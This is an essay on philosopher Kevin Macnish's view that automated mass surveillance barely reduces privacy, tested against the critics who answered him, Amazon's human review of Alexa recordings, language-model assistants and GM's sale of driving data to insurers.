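# Kevin Macnish on mass surveillance by private companies and data brokers

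## The unread diary: what Macnish means by a loss of privacy

Kevin Macnish is a philosopher who works on the ethics of surveillance. His article "Mass Surveillance: A Private Affair?" appeared in *The Ethics of State Mass Surveillance*, a 2020 special issue of the journal Moral Philosophy and Politics. In it he argues that mass surveillance does little to reduce people's privacy but wrongs them deeply in other ways. He defines mass surveillance as the automated collection and processing of people's data, whether or not those people are liable to surveillance. Both intelligence agencies and companies do this. Data brokers, for example, gather personal data, usually on people who are not their customers, and sell it or scores based on it. Whether Macnish's view fits data brokers depends first on what he counts as a loss of privacy, which he had worked out in an earlier article about state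 spying.

Macnish was an analyst and manager at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and at the US Department of Defense before he took a doctorate at Leeds in 2013, according to the 4TU.Ethics and Technology profile *Kevin Macnish*. He was at the University of Twente in the Netherlands when the 2020 article appeared. He joined the consultancy Sopra Steria in early 2021 and began to lead its ethics and sustainability team in 2023, as he recounts in the company's *Introducing Dr Kevin Macnish*. His books include *The Ethics of Surveillance* (2018), an introduction to the field, and volumes on big data and democracy (2020) and on surveillance in emergencies (2023).

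### One programme, two meanings of privacy

In 2013 Edward Snowden disclosed that GCHQ and its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), were collecting internet and telephone data in bulk. Analysts could search the data, but nobody read most of it. Macnish's article *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2018, published online in 2016) starts from the way people talked past one another after the disclosures. Senator Rand Paul and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, spoke of an invasion of privacy. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, replied that the agency's programmes protected Americans' privacy. The journalist Steven Levy interviewed NSA officials and came away with the impression that they saw no threat to privacy in merely collecting the data.

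Macnish attributes the disagreement to different understandings of "privacy". The NSA's critics hold the control account, on which people lose privacy when they lose control over who can get at their information, so everyone whose email the agency copied lost privacy at the moment of copying. Its defenders hold the access account, on which people lose privacy only when someone actually gets at their information, as when an analyst opens a file. The control account has far more support among scholars, a level of support that the lawyer Paul Schwartz called "staggering". Macnish accepts the access account and so shares the NSA's understanding of privacy, but he disagrees with its conclusion that the collection did no harm.

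Macnish's argument is mainly about informational privacy, which concerns facts about a person rather than private spaces or the body. He assumes throughout that a human accesses the information, and leaves open whether a search by a machine would count.

### The diary in the café

Macnish imagines a man who leaves his diary on a café table and comes back for it half an hour later. The man panics when he sees that a stranger at another table has it, but she smiles and hands it over. She explains that she saw him leave without it and has kept it shut and out of other people's reach, because she knows how intimate her own diary is. The man had no control over the diary for those thirty minutes. Macnish concludes that he lost no privacy, although he had reason to fear that he had.

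Macnish then changes the example so that the owner is a public figure, the diary contains material that could damage his career, and the stranger may be less kind. In one version, she reads it out of curiosity, lies about having done so and does nothing more. In another, she reads it and demands £100,000 to keep quiet. In a third, a telephone call keeps her from opening the diary, but she guesses from the owner's face that it contains something worth hiding and demands the £100,000 anyway.

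| | She attempts no blackmail | She attempts blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| **She leaves the diary unread** | Scenario 1: no loss of privacy, no loss of security | Scenario 4: no loss of privacy, loss of security |
| **She reads the diary** | Scenario 2: loss of privacy, no loss of security | Scenario 3: loss of privacy, loss of security |

Macnish concludes from this table that control is neither necessary nor sufficient for privacy. If one accepts his verdicts, the table shows that control is not necessary, because the owner loses control in all four scenarios but keeps his privacy in two. The argument that control is not sufficient is weaker. Macnish points out that the customer has control of the diary every time, while the owner loses privacy only some of the time, but this is the same observation described from the customer's side. Showing that control is not sufficient requires a person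 who has full control over his information and still lacks privacy, and nobody in the table fits that description. The philosopher William Parent described such a person in 1983, a man who freely tells a friend everything about himself and ends up with less privacy than he had, though he is in control throughout. Macnish takes the same view of confidences between friends, so he can justify this second claim, but not from the diary scenarios.

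The relevant comparison for mass surveillance is between Scenarios 2 and 4. In Scenario 2, the silent reader takes the owner's privacy and, by stipulation, nothing further happens. In Scenario 4, the blackmailer never opens the diary, so he leaves the owner's privacy intact but attacks his security interest, meaning his interest in not being harmed through the use of information about him. Macnish judges the blackmail worse, and it is hard to disagree, since the blackmailer can do more harm without opening the diary than the silent reader does by reading it.

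It matters where that harm comes from, though. In Scenario 1 the owner lost exactly as much control and came to no harm, so the loss of control cannot be what hurts him in Scenario 4. What hurts him is the demand for money, together with his belief that she has read the diary. Macnish makes use of the point about belief. Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the panopticon, whose inmates could never tell whether the warder in the central tower was watching, and expected them to behave as if he always were. People who suspect that the state may be reading their mail can go the same way, staying home from a demonstration or keeping an unpopular opinion to themselves, even if no official ever looks. (Macnish has a separate argument from the risk that comes with a "new controller", his name for whoever takes control of information that another person used to control.)

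Macnish concedes that the café example fits GCHQ poorly, since the agency did not come across people's email by chance, and he offers another. A spy aims a laser microphone at a closed window and hears a couple talking inside. He violates their informational privacy because he set out to listen. A passer-by who cannot help overhearing them through an open window diminishes their privacy but does not violate it. If the couple suspect the spy and play music against the glass, so that he hears only the music, Macnish says that he has done wrong and attempted a violation, but has not violated their informational privacy.

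### Inness's objections

Macnish considers Julie Inness, author of *Privacy, Intimacy, and Isolation* (1992), the most thorough defender of the control account. She raises three objections to the access account, and he answers each at length.

Inness objects that the access account makes privacy morally neutral, merely a fact about who has accessed what, whereas people talk of enjoying their privacy. On that account Robinson Crusoe had a great deal of privacy, yet nobody imagines him thanking his rescuer for reducing it. Macnish replies that Inness has counted every fact about Crusoe as private. A rescuer who notices that Crusoe has grown a beard takes no privacy from him. Inness limits her own account to intimate matters, and she gives no reason why her opponents can't do the same. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't fully answer the Crusoe example, because he must also have had intimate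 secrets that nobody learned for years, and he didn't enjoy that. Macnish's other reply is better. He argues that privacy is not always good, since it also protects robbers and people who beat their spouses. Inness had anticipated this and objected that the evil lies in what such people do in private. Macnish therefore relies more on the example of intimate relationships. If privacy were always valuable, he argues, giving any of it up would always be wrong, but people give it up to those they love without doing wrong.

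Inness also complains that the access account leaves no room for shared privacy. She says that when she lets a trusted friend read a personal letter, she includes the friend in her privacy and loses none of it. Macnish replies that a private conversation between husband and wife is shared privacy on either account, because the two of them keep it from everyone else. He also accepts the implication Inness finds absurd, that someone who shows a friend a letter loses some privacy. He thinks this sounds strange only because the gain in intimacy is so much more important. There is little beyond intuition to decide between them here.

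Inness's remaining objection is the one that later critics revived. She imagines hiding under her bed from a peeping Tom at the window, or dragging a friend into a closet so that an eavesdropper cannot hear them. On the access account, these are only threatened violations of privacy. Inness thinks they are real ones because she has to hide in a place that ought to be under her control, and she would shout from the closet that the man *is* invading her privacy. Macnish says people shout that because it is quick and has more force. He accepts that the peeping Tom violates a private space by looking into the bedroom, but he finds no violation of informational privacy in either case. He compares them with a milder case, in which two friends at a crowded party notice a man standing near them with nobody to talk to and put off their conversation until the next day. Few people would say that the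 man had violated the privacy of their conversation, since it never took place.

If an email account is a private space, an agency could invade it without reading a word. Macnish discusses this briefly and agrees that hacking into an account would be such an invasion. But as he describes it, the agencies intercepted mail in transit, while companies such as Google or Yahoo had charge of it. He compares this to scanning a letter inside a borrowed briefcase with the permission of both the courier and the briefcase's owner, and he stops short of saying that such a scan invades no private space.

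### The tap on an idle telephone

In *Too Much Info* (2021; online July 2020), Mainz and Uhrenfeldt begin by distinguishing how much privacy a person has from whether somebody has violated her right to it, a distinction Macnish did not keep clear. A woman who invites strangers to observe her at home has less privacy than before, but nobody has violated her right. Macnish writes that the diary owner's privacy is neither "lessened" nor "violated". Mainz and Uhrenfeldt take him to be making both claims, and they focus on the one about the right.

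They agree that nobody violates the owner's right in the café, but they deny that this is because the diary stays closed. They argue instead that the owner himself is responsible for the loss of control, because he forgot the diary. Suppose that a storm blows the diary out of a half-zipped bag, it lands open on the pavement, and a kind pedestrian who picks it up cannot avoid reading a few lines. The pedestrian has accessed the information, but there is still no violation. They conclude that neither case is a violation because no other person is responsible for the loss of control.

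This falls short as an argument against Macnish. The windblown diary shows that access can occur without a violation, but the control account needs a violation to be possible without access. Macnish can also say that the pedestrian, like the passer-by at the open window, diminishes the owner's privacy without violating anything. The criticism is stronger against the comparison with bulk collection, because nobody's carelessness put the emails in the NSA's store. If responsibility matters as much as Mainz and Uhrenfeldt believe, the diary is a poor guide to what the agencies did, and the argument has to rely on the example of the spy with the microphone.

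Another of their cases concerns access itself. Smith taps the telephone of his neighbour Jones with a device that leaves Jones's property rights untouched. Jones is on holiday for several months and never uses the telephone, so Smith hears nothing. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt think Smith has clearly violated Jones's right to privacy anyway, and that only a control account can explain how. Someone might object that Smith has at least learned that the line was silent, but they reply that their verdict would be the same if the tap had broken without his knowledge, so that he did not learn even that.

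The obvious danger for them is that a control account will find violations everywhere. Judith Jarvis Thomson made this objection in 1975 with a neighbour who invents an X-ray device that can see through walls. The people next door can no longer control whether he looks at them, yet he violates their right only when he trains the device on their house. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt therefore separate two kinds of control:

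- A person has **negative control** over a piece of information if she is capable of preventing someone who tries to get at it from succeeding.
- She has **republican control** only if the other person lacks the ability to get at it in the first place, whether or not he tries. The name comes from Philip Pettit's idea of republican freedom, on which a slave with a kindly master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he chose.

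The inventor of the X-ray device deprives his neighbours of republican control just by owning it, and the woman holding the diary does the same to its owner. Negative control survives in both cases because neither person tries to look, whereas Smith does. On the refined account, then, A violates B's right to privacy if and only if B involuntarily loses negative control over personal information through an action for which A is responsible. The matching access account adds the condition that somebody must actually access the information.

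When Mainz and Uhrenfeldt return to the NSA, they say that storing people's data takes away those people's negative control even if no employee ever looks at it. Their own distinction does not obviously allow this, because a database that nobody has opened seems much like an X-ray device that nobody has switched on. To reach their conclusion, they have to treat collecting data as already an attempt to access it, as fitting the tap was. That may be right, but they do not argue for it.

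The tap is a less novel problem for Macnish than it looks, because his spy who hears only music is in nearly the same position as Smith. Both set out to listen in, and neither hears any conversation. Macnish had already said that such people do wrong by attempting a violation, and Mainz soon came to agree.

### Menges, and Mainz's second thoughts

Meanwhile, someone who agrees with Macnish about the diary had defended the control account. Control theorists face a dilemma that combines two familiar counterexamples, according to Lundgren (2020) in *A Dilemma for Privacy as Control*. In the café case, a person loses control but keeps their privacy, while Parent's man, who tells his friend everything, keeps control but loses his privacy. Lundgren thinks that a control theorist can deal with either counterexample but not with both.

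Menges (2020), in *A Defense of Privacy as Control*, replies that the answer depends on the kind of control. He borrows an example from John Locke, in which a man stays in a room because he likes the company, not knowing that the only door is locked. The man has no effective choice about staying, yet he stays of his own accord. Menges calls this kind of control source control and proposes that privacy consists in it. A person has privacy about a piece of information if, when it reaches anyone else at all, she is the right kind of source of that flow. While the diary stays shut, its contents have reached no one, and the owner could still be the one to tell the stranger what it says, so the owner has lost no privacy.

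Menges applies this to the agencies in *Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?* (2020), which directly follows Macnish's article in the special issue. Suppose the NSA's store contains the fact that Anna wrote to her psychotherapist on Friday at noon. Until an employee looks, the NSA can still learn this from Anna herself. Menges concludes that Keith Alexander was right about privacy but, like Macnish, adds that the collection may still have been illegitimate. He gives a further reason of his own, that holding data on people gives the holder power over them.

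The two philosophers disagree only about willing disclosure. If the diary's owner returns and freely asks the stranger to read the last entry, the owner loses privacy on Macnish's account but not on Menges's. Menges admits that intuitions conflict here and that he does not know exactly what makes someone the right kind of source. He is also cautious about disclosure online, where many people do not fully understand the platforms they use and so lack full control over what they reveal.

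Mainz (2021), in *An Indirect Argument for the Access Theory of Privacy*, uses a case of willing disclosure to challenge Menges's account. The inhabitants of his imaginary Private Ville live in brick houses, and outsiders wiretap them against their will. The inhabitants then all choose to move into houses of thin glass. The outsiders stop wiretapping and instead watch and listen from outside, as can anyone who walks by. If the inhabitants chose this freely, Menges's account implies that the move *increased* their privacy. That is very hard to believe, which counts in favour of Macnish's view that people can give privacy away.

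Mainz's main argument concerns his own earlier proposal. He asks whether negative control could define privacy itself, and finds that a carefully worded version can meet the standard counterexamples. On this version, a person keeps negative control as long as she does not give others access to her information and they either do not try to get it or try and fail. She therefore loses negative control only when somebody gets access, by force or by invitation. The control account then gives the same result as the access account in every case, and an access theorist can say that access explained those results all along. Mainz calls the argument indirect in his title. It defeats one version of the control account, and somebody may still find a better one.

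Mainz has partly changed his mind about the idle telephone. He denies that Jones clearly has less privacy, and now finds it more intuitive to say that Smith *attempted* to violate Jones's right. This is awkward for him because the telephone was the main example he and Uhrenfeldt used to support a negative-control theory of the right to privacy. He holds that theory, together with an access theory of privacy, in the summary of his thesis of the same year, *I Know What You Will Do Next Summer*, and *Privacy Rights, and Why Negative Control is Not a Dead End* (Mainz and Uhrenfeldt 2022) continues to defend it.

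### Privacy and the right to it

Macnish's position on the narrower question holds up well against his critics. They have not produced a convincing case in which a person loses privacy although nobody has learned anything about her. Menges, who rejects the access account, agrees that no privacy is lost while the diary or email remains unread.

Lundgren argues that because the right to privacy is a right to privacy itself, it cannot be a right to control if privacy is not a form of control. Munch, in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, argues that the right can be violated even when no privacy is lost. He imagines a man who hides a camera in another's house and never watches the footage, and a woman who reads someone's diary but reasons so badly that she forms only false beliefs. Neither gains any knowledge, yet both seem to violate a right to privacy. Munch explains such violations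 as acts of inquiry, in which a person wants the answer to a question and takes steps towards it, even if they never finish. Gathering evidence is part of inquiring, but buying an X-ray device only provides the means to inquire, so Thomson's neighbour does not violate the right until he points it at the wall. On this account, bulk collection, like the hidden camera, violates the right even if nobody examines the data.

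This is more persuasive than the appeal to negative control because it gives a reason to treat collection differently from the mere power to look. It isn't conclusive, since Macnish can still call the hidden camera an attempt, and he already thinks such attempts are wrong, so the disagreement is partly about labels. But the label matters for his advice about the NSA. He calls privacy a red herring in that debate because officials can reply that they violate nobody's privacy except in specific, targeted cases. That reply answers a critic who says the agency has reduced everyone's privacy, but not one who says, with Munch, that the agency violated people's right to privacy when it gathered the data.

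## Voice assistants: whether a machine that processes your words reduces your privacy

Macnish's article on the NSA ended with a problem he did not try to solve. The agency's computers searched its collected data, presumably all of it, for key words and phrases. Macnish conceded that if a computer's search counts as access, then the agency grossly violated people's privacy even on the access account, and its defenders could no longer say that almost all the data went unread.

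In *Mass Surveillance* (2020), Macnish answers that such a search does not count. He defines informational privacy in terms of actual access by someone who can understand what the information means, and argues as follows:

1. People lose informational privacy only when someone who can understand their private information actually accesses it.
2. Automated systems lack this understanding.
3. Automated systems therefore cannot, of themselves, reduce anyone's privacy.

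The requirement of understanding should apply to people as well as machines. If the stranger in the café had opened the diary but could not read the language, the owner would have lost no privacy, at least until the stranger found a translator. The words "of themselves" also matter, because a computer can pass what it finds to a person who does understand it. Macnish therefore claims only that automated mass surveillance causes no *significant* loss of privacy.

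### The Chinese room

Machines lack what Macnish calls semantic understanding, a grasp of what information means as opposed to the processing of its symbols by rule. The best-known argument for this is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980 and which is among the keywords of Macnish's article. In Searle's example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook to find which characters to pass back. The rules are so good that the people outside believe he speaks Chinese, though he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer also handles symbols by their shape, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

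In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man who doesn't understand Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Suppose somebody passes him a love letter in Chinese, followed by questions about it. Even if he answers every question correctly, it would be odd to say that he has learned the writer's secrets. Macnish's argument requires the same conclusion about a server that scans email.

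A common reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still understand nothing. Philosophers still argue about whether this answer succeeds. Searle concluded that no computer can understand merely by virtue of being a computer, but Macnish needs only the weaker claim that the systems actually in use don't understand. That claim was once easy to accept. A filter that flags every message containing "bomb", for example, plainly doesn't know what a bomb is. In *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?* (2009), the philosopher Vincent Müller thought almost everyone accepted the claim about the computers of his day.

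### Amazon's software and Amazon's staff

Alexa, the voice assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers, is another of the article's keywords. An Echo detects its "wake word" by matching patterns of sound, then sends a recording of the request to Amazon's servers, where software transcribes it and works out a response. If Macnish is right, a woman who asks Alexa about a rash loses no privacy at any of these stages.

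But in April 2019 Bloomberg Law's *Is Anyone Listening to You on Alexa?* revealed that Amazon employed thousands of people to listen to recordings from customers' homes and offices. The reviewers transcribed and annotated the recordings to improve the software. Some of them were contractors, and they worked in places from Boston to Costa Rica, India and Romania, according to Privacy International's *Hey Alexa, what do Amazon workers know about me?* A reviewer who hears the question about the rash understands it, so Macnish's definition does allow for a loss of privacy here.

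*The 'Less Sexy Side' of A.I.* (Newcomb, 2019) reported Amazon's reply that it used an extremely small number of recordings from random customers and that the employees could not identify them. Anonymity does help protect privacy. In *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, the philosophers David Elliott and Eldon Soifer (2022) imagine a woman who has to go out in public with only a small towel to cover her. She may protect her privacy best by wrapping it around her head, so that no one recognizes her. But this comparison supports Amazon only if a recording gives no clue to who is speaking, and people at home say one another's names.

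Few customers could have known about the reviewers. Lee (2019) pointed out in *Big tech, privacy, and who's really listening* that the word "human" did not appear in Alexa's privacy policy. People may also tell a machine things they would keep from a person. In *Peeping HALs*, the legal scholar Ryan Calo (2010) cites SGT Star, a chatbot on the US Army's recruitment site. A gay man who would not have asked a recruiter about the army's policy on gay soldiers might have asked the chatbot, and the army recorded every chat. People who speak freely because they think only software is listening have more privacy to lose when a person listens too.

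Lee reported in August 2019 that Amazon, Google and Apple had said they would halt human review. Amazon still uses human reviewers, and in *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* it describes human review of "an extremely small sample" of interactions as standard in the industry. Customers can delete their recordings, have Amazon delete them after three or 18 months, or choose not to save them. Even then, Amazon keeps the written transcripts for 30 days after the last exchange in a conversation. It may also keep using systems it trained on a customer's data after deleting that data.

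Until March 2025, owners of three Echo models could have the speaker process their requests itself, without sending the audio to Amazon. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Amazon withdrew the option on 28 March and switched those customers to the setting under which it deletes recordings after processing. *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* (Paul, 2025) quotes Amazon's defence that its generative AI features rely on the processing power of its cloud. On the control account, these customers lost privacy because they could no longer keep their words inside the house. On Macnish's account they lost none, because it makes no difference to privacy whether software runs in a kitchen or a data centre. Their risk of losing privacy did rise, however, because an Amazon employee can read a transcript that Amazon holds.

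### The neighbour's cat

Elliott and Soifer agree with Macnish about machines, and they give a reason why understanding should matter to privacy. People care how others see them. They usually know more about themselves than anyone else does, which lets them choose what to reveal to whom. They also learn from how others respond. Someone who wants to seem witty may conclude that he isn't very witty if nobody laughs at his jokes. Elliott and Soifer call this persona-building and think it helps people become autonomous. They call people's interest in being able to do it an interest in privacy per se.

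They distinguish privacy per se from a security interest. Tony Doyle's "perfect voyeur" watches someone and never does anything harmful with what he learns, so he violates her privacy but leaves her security interests intact. In an example they borrow from Macnish, a robot gathers evidence that someone has broken the law and starts legal action without any person forming an opinion of him. This harms his security but not his privacy per se.

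Elliott and Soifer compare software that gathers personal data to a cat. A woman goes about her day while the neighbour's cat watches her. She may feel a little self-conscious, but the cat does not threaten her privacy the way its owner would, because it attaches no meaning to what it sees. They think that software which compiles a profile of her is much more like the cat than the owner. On this view, people who complain about their privacy when software gathers their data are largely mistaken, though they may have good reason to fear for their security or to worry that a person will look at the data later.

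Elliott and Soifer's argument improves on an appeal to the Chinese room alone. Searle's argument is about what it takes to understand a language, and someone could accept it and still wonder why privacy should depend on understanding. Elliott and Soifer answer that only a being that understands can think well or badly of us. Their comparison with a cat is less convincing as a description of a company's computers, because computers, unlike cats, keep records.

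### Objections to the harmless machine

When Google introduced Gmail, its computers scanned messages to choose advertisements, and an executive said that worrying about this was like worrying about "your dog seeing you naked". In *NSA Robots are "Collecting" Your Data, Too*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier replies that a dog can't remember the details or tell anyone, whereas a computer can store what it receives, alert a person to it and make decisions based on it. Hackers can also steal the data, and the FBI can demand it from Google. Schneier concludes that the possibility of somebody looking at the data is enough to make it surveillance.

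Macnish can accept nearly all of this. He too classes automated collection as surveillance, and the dangers on Schneier's list are either ways a person might later get access or harms to security interests. These dangers are reasons to object to the computer, but they do not show that it has already reduced anyone's privacy. Schneier makes that further claim in *Data and Goliath* (2015). He asks whether people would accept a camera in the bedroom if rules governed when the police could look at the footage. He says they would object because the harm to privacy comes from the automatic collection and analysis.

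A camera in a couple's bedroom is a harder case for Macnish, who held in his earlier article that his arguments apply equally to private spaces, so an unwatched camera there would not reduce their privacy. His best answer is that if the camera immediately destroyed every image and the couple knew this for certain, much of their objection would disappear, which suggests that they mostly feared being watched. Some people would still want the camera removed, and Macnish would have to explain their reaction as a habit formed around cameras that do have viewers.

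Müller's objection starts closer to Macnish's own position, because he too holds that nobody violates privacy unless someone understands the information. He was replying to defenders of the NSA such as Judge Richard Posner, who had written that machine processing "cannot, as such, invade privacy". Müller argues that if a machine understands the personal data it analyses, it breaches people's privacy, and if it does not, a human being must complete the analysis and breaches their privacy by doing so. The second possibility was the realistic one when he wrote. Searches for terrorists produce so many false matches that even supporters of data mining did not want it to trigger law enforcement automatically. One American terrorism list held 325,000 names, for what officials said were more than 200,000 people. Müller assumes that nearly all of them were innocent, but somebody has to look at the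 files to find out.

But a person needs to look only at the files that the machine picks out. The argument therefore establishes a loss of privacy for the people whose files are picked out, which Macnish never denied, but not for the millions whose mail the machine passed over. Müller reaches his stronger conclusion, that all unauthorised data mining violates the right to privacy, by treating it as a right to decide who may use one's information and for what, which is the control account again. Businesses also have less need than the police for a person to check the results. An irrelevant advertisement does little harm, so a company can let software place it unchecked, and Alexa can play a song without anyone at Amazon knowing. Unchecked decisions about credit or insurance can do more harm, and can do it without anyone reading the data.

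Calo is concerned with machines that seem like people. Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to technology, visited a robot called Cog whose head turned to follow her. She was embarrassed to find that this made her happy and that she was competing with another visitor for its attention. Even pictures can affect people. In an experiment that Calo describes, 96 volunteers could anonymously donate money or keep it, and those who saw a photograph of a robot with an expressive face gave about 30% more. In another, people paid for their coffee on an honour system far more often under a picture of eyes than under a picture of flowers. Calo fears that as such machines spread to bedrooms and cars, people will feel watched even if the machines collect nothing, and will lose the solitude in which they can think and misbehave a little.

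Macnish has a good reply as far as informational privacy goes. A picture of eyes collects no information about anyone's coffee, so these effects must come from a feeling that somebody is there. He had already used Bentham's prison to show that such feelings change behaviour even when no access occurs. But this reply does not answer Calo's main worry, because people also value solitude as a form of privacy, and a definition based on information does not cover it.

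### Assistants that can summarise a letter

Everyone in these exchanges assumed that computers do not understand what they process, which is much less obvious now. Schneier (2026) distinguishes mass surveillance, which computers made cheap long ago, from spying, which still required a person to listen to a conversation and make sense of it. He argues in *AI and Mass Spying* that a language model can do that work too. It can turn an hour-long meeting into a page of notes, or sort millions of conversations by topic and list who is talking about what.

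Machine summaries weaken Macnish's conclusion even if the model understands nothing. The volume of the NSA's data used to protect most people, because analysts had time to open very little of it. An official who reads a one-page summary of a private conversation learns what was in it without listening to it. The machine allows one reader to do what once took hundreds, so the loss of privacy may no longer be insignificant, even though the machine has not reduced anyone's privacy "of itself".

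Personal agents, which handle a user's affairs for her, raise the question of whether the machine itself reduces her privacy. Alexa+, the newest version of Amazon's assistant, can summarise files that a customer shares with it and order goods for her. Amazon explains in its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* that the assistant uses her notes, her calendars, and the emails and attachments she sends it to answer her and personalise its responses. If she mentions that she likes Thai food, it may consider this when she next asks for a restaurant. If she has talked about snorkelling gear and beaches, it may also pass this on to the outside developer of a music service, so that the service can make her a holiday playlist.

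Whether such a system understands her letters depends on what understanding requires. We normally judge that a human secretary has understood a letter if she can summarise it, answer questions about it and do what it calls for. Language models now pass this test much of the time. If passing it is enough, the second step of Macnish's argument is false of them, and his own definition implies that the assistant reduces her privacy, because it has actually accessed private information and can understand what it means. The loss would extend to every message the assistant handled, whereas the reviewers of 2019 heard only a sample. A speaker that only matches the sound of its wake word would still not reduce privacy.

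Macnish could keep the second step by insisting on Searle's standard, under which no performance, however good, proves that a program understands. The man in the room answered every question about the love letter without understanding it. But a customer could then watch everything an assistant did with her correspondence and still not know whether she had lost any privacy. The owner of the diary was in doubt too, but a witness in the café could have told him whether the stranger had read it.

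The legal scholar Ian Kerr (2019) takes a position in between. In *Schrödinger's Robot*, he rejects the common view that robots and AI systems do not matter to privacy law because they are not sentient and lack human-level cognition. He argues that some of them already diminish people's privacy without any human involvement, and that the question is what kind of awareness this takes. Elliott and Soifer would ask whether the assistant forms an opinion of its user. In 2022 they could say that people hardly ever see how software has profiled them and so learn little about themselves from it. But Alexa+ adapts its tone to the conversation and can sound excited or sympathetic. A user who starts choosing her words to make a good impression on it is building a persona for a machine. If nothing in the machine forms an impression, she has lost no privacy per se, though it would be hard to persuade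 her of that.

The standard of ordinary competence seems to me to fit Macnish's purpose better, because people who fear being read mostly fear what a competent reader can find out and do. He can adopt this standard without giving up his definition. He wrote that systems *which lack understanding* cannot diminish privacy, and that claim doesn't cover a system that understands by this standard.

A customer who gives her own letters to such an assistant would then lose some privacy by choice, as she does when she shows a letter to a friend, and nobody would have violated her right to privacy. But if she shares a friend's email about his divorce so that Alexa can summarise it, he loses privacy too, although he agreed only to her reading it.

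## Driving data sold to insurers: harm when nobody reads the file

A data broker buys records from companies that deal with people directly, matches them to names and addresses, and sells the result as raw data, a report or a score. It can sell the same record to many buyers. In the United States, a broker whose reports help lenders or insurers assess individuals is legally a consumer reporting agency.

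Two such agencies, Verisk Analytics and LexisNexis Risk Solutions, bought driving data from the car maker General Motors (GM). They wanted to build a driver rating to market to car insurers, according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), and GM reportedly made about $20 million from the two agencies. Bloomberg Law's *General Motors to Pay $12 Million to End Driver Data Probe* (2026) notes that GM is also one of the hundreds of companies on California's register of data brokers. The trade is a good test of Macnish's view because it may have cost drivers money without anyone reading about their driving.

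### From the brake pedal to the premium

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, announced a case against GM in January 2025 and closed it with a settlement on 13 January 2026. The *Complaint* describes the trade in detail, but its claims are allegations, which GM neither admits nor denies under the *Decision and Order*.

GM offered a feature called Smart Driver as part of its OnStar connected-car service. Drivers could earn badges and keep up "streaks" of good driving, and GM told them the data would help them assess their habits. Most signed up at the dealership, where a single button accepted both Smart Driver and an unrelated service that sent maintenance alerts. The summary on the next screen listed the alerts but not Smart Driver. Dealership staff allegedly earned bonuses for enrolling customers, as Smalley reported in *GM settles with 36 states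 for selling driver data* (2026).

| Where the data is | What happens there | Person or program |
|---|---|---|
| The car | Software that starts with the ignition records hard braking, hard acceleration, speeds over 80 mph and seat-belt use, with the time and place | Program |
| GM | The car sends its records when the driver switches off the ignition, and GM passes some of them on after each trip | Program |
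| LexisNexis and Verisk | The agencies match the records to a customer through the vehicle identification number and compile a report, typically covering six months | Presumably a program |
| The insurer | The insurer refuses cover, cancels it or raises the premium | Unknown |
| The driver | The driver gets a notice of the decision, asks for the report and reads it | Person |

People at GM agreed to supply driving data to Verisk in December 2016 and to LexisNexis in August 2019, but they could do so without opening anyone's file. The only people the FTC describes reading the reports are drivers. Some found hundreds of entries about their driving. One told GM, "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company."

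Another program recorded the location of as many as nine million cars every three seconds. GM licensed this data to a British company, Wejo, which could license it to others for uses such as planning roads and analysing outdoor advertising. The records were precise enough to follow one car as it circled a hospital parking garage. Somebody, presumably at the FTC, must have looked at that driver's movements to find this out. If the investigators knew who the driver was, on Macnish's account the investigation may have reduced the driver's privacy more than the sale did.

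GM stopped supplying the two agencies in March 2024, after the New York Times exposed the practice, and shut Smart Driver down that June. In October 2026 it agreed to pay $220 million to settle with 35 states and the District of Columbia, according to Claims Journal's *GM Paying $220 Million to Settle Allegations It Violated Driver Privacy* (2026). Those states say that GM sold data on nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces $220M Multistate Settlement with General Motors* refers to insurers using the data to help set rates for "some consumers", and the states do not say that all of these drivers paid more. A similar lawsuit by Texas is still open.

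### Who pays, who gains and who decides

Macnish uses a table from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff to explain the risk that comes with a new controller. The table lists five situations in which somebody decides whether to take a risk, and the letters A, B and C stand for different parties.

| Row | Who bears the cost | Who benefits | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A man with no dependants gambles his own money |
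| 2 | A | A | B | A legislator who does not ride makes motorcyclists wear helmets |
| 3 | A | B | A | Firefighters enter the burning World Trade Center to save others |
| 4 | A | B | B | Bankers before the crash of 2007–08 take risks with other people's money |
| 5 | A | B | C | An independent judge settles a dispute between two people |

The decision-maker in row 3 will tend to be too cautious, because she can only lose. In row 4 she will tend to be too bold, because somebody else suffers if things go wrong. Macnish thinks row 4 is often the most troubling of the five, though he accepts that bold decisions can lead to good changes, such as new inventions.

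People who control their own information are in row 1. A celebrity couple can sell their wedding photographs to a magazine or keep them private, and they live with the result either way. But if one of them leaves a diary full of his affairs in a café, the woman who picks it up now controls that information. She can sell it and keep the money, while his reputation suffers. He moves from row 1 to row 4 when she picks up the diary, before she has read any of it. Her conscience or the law may restrain her, but he now has to rely on that.

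Macnish did not discuss car data, but the argument applies to it easily. A driver who installs her insurer's tracking app hoping for a discount is roughly in row 1, since she chooses the risk and gains or loses by it. With Smart Driver, GM decided to sell the data and took the payment, while the drivers faced the higher premiums. If the figures of $20 million and 10.3 million drivers are both right, GM earned about $2 per driver. Even a small rise in a premium would cost a driver more than that, but GM had little reason to consider a cost it did not bear.

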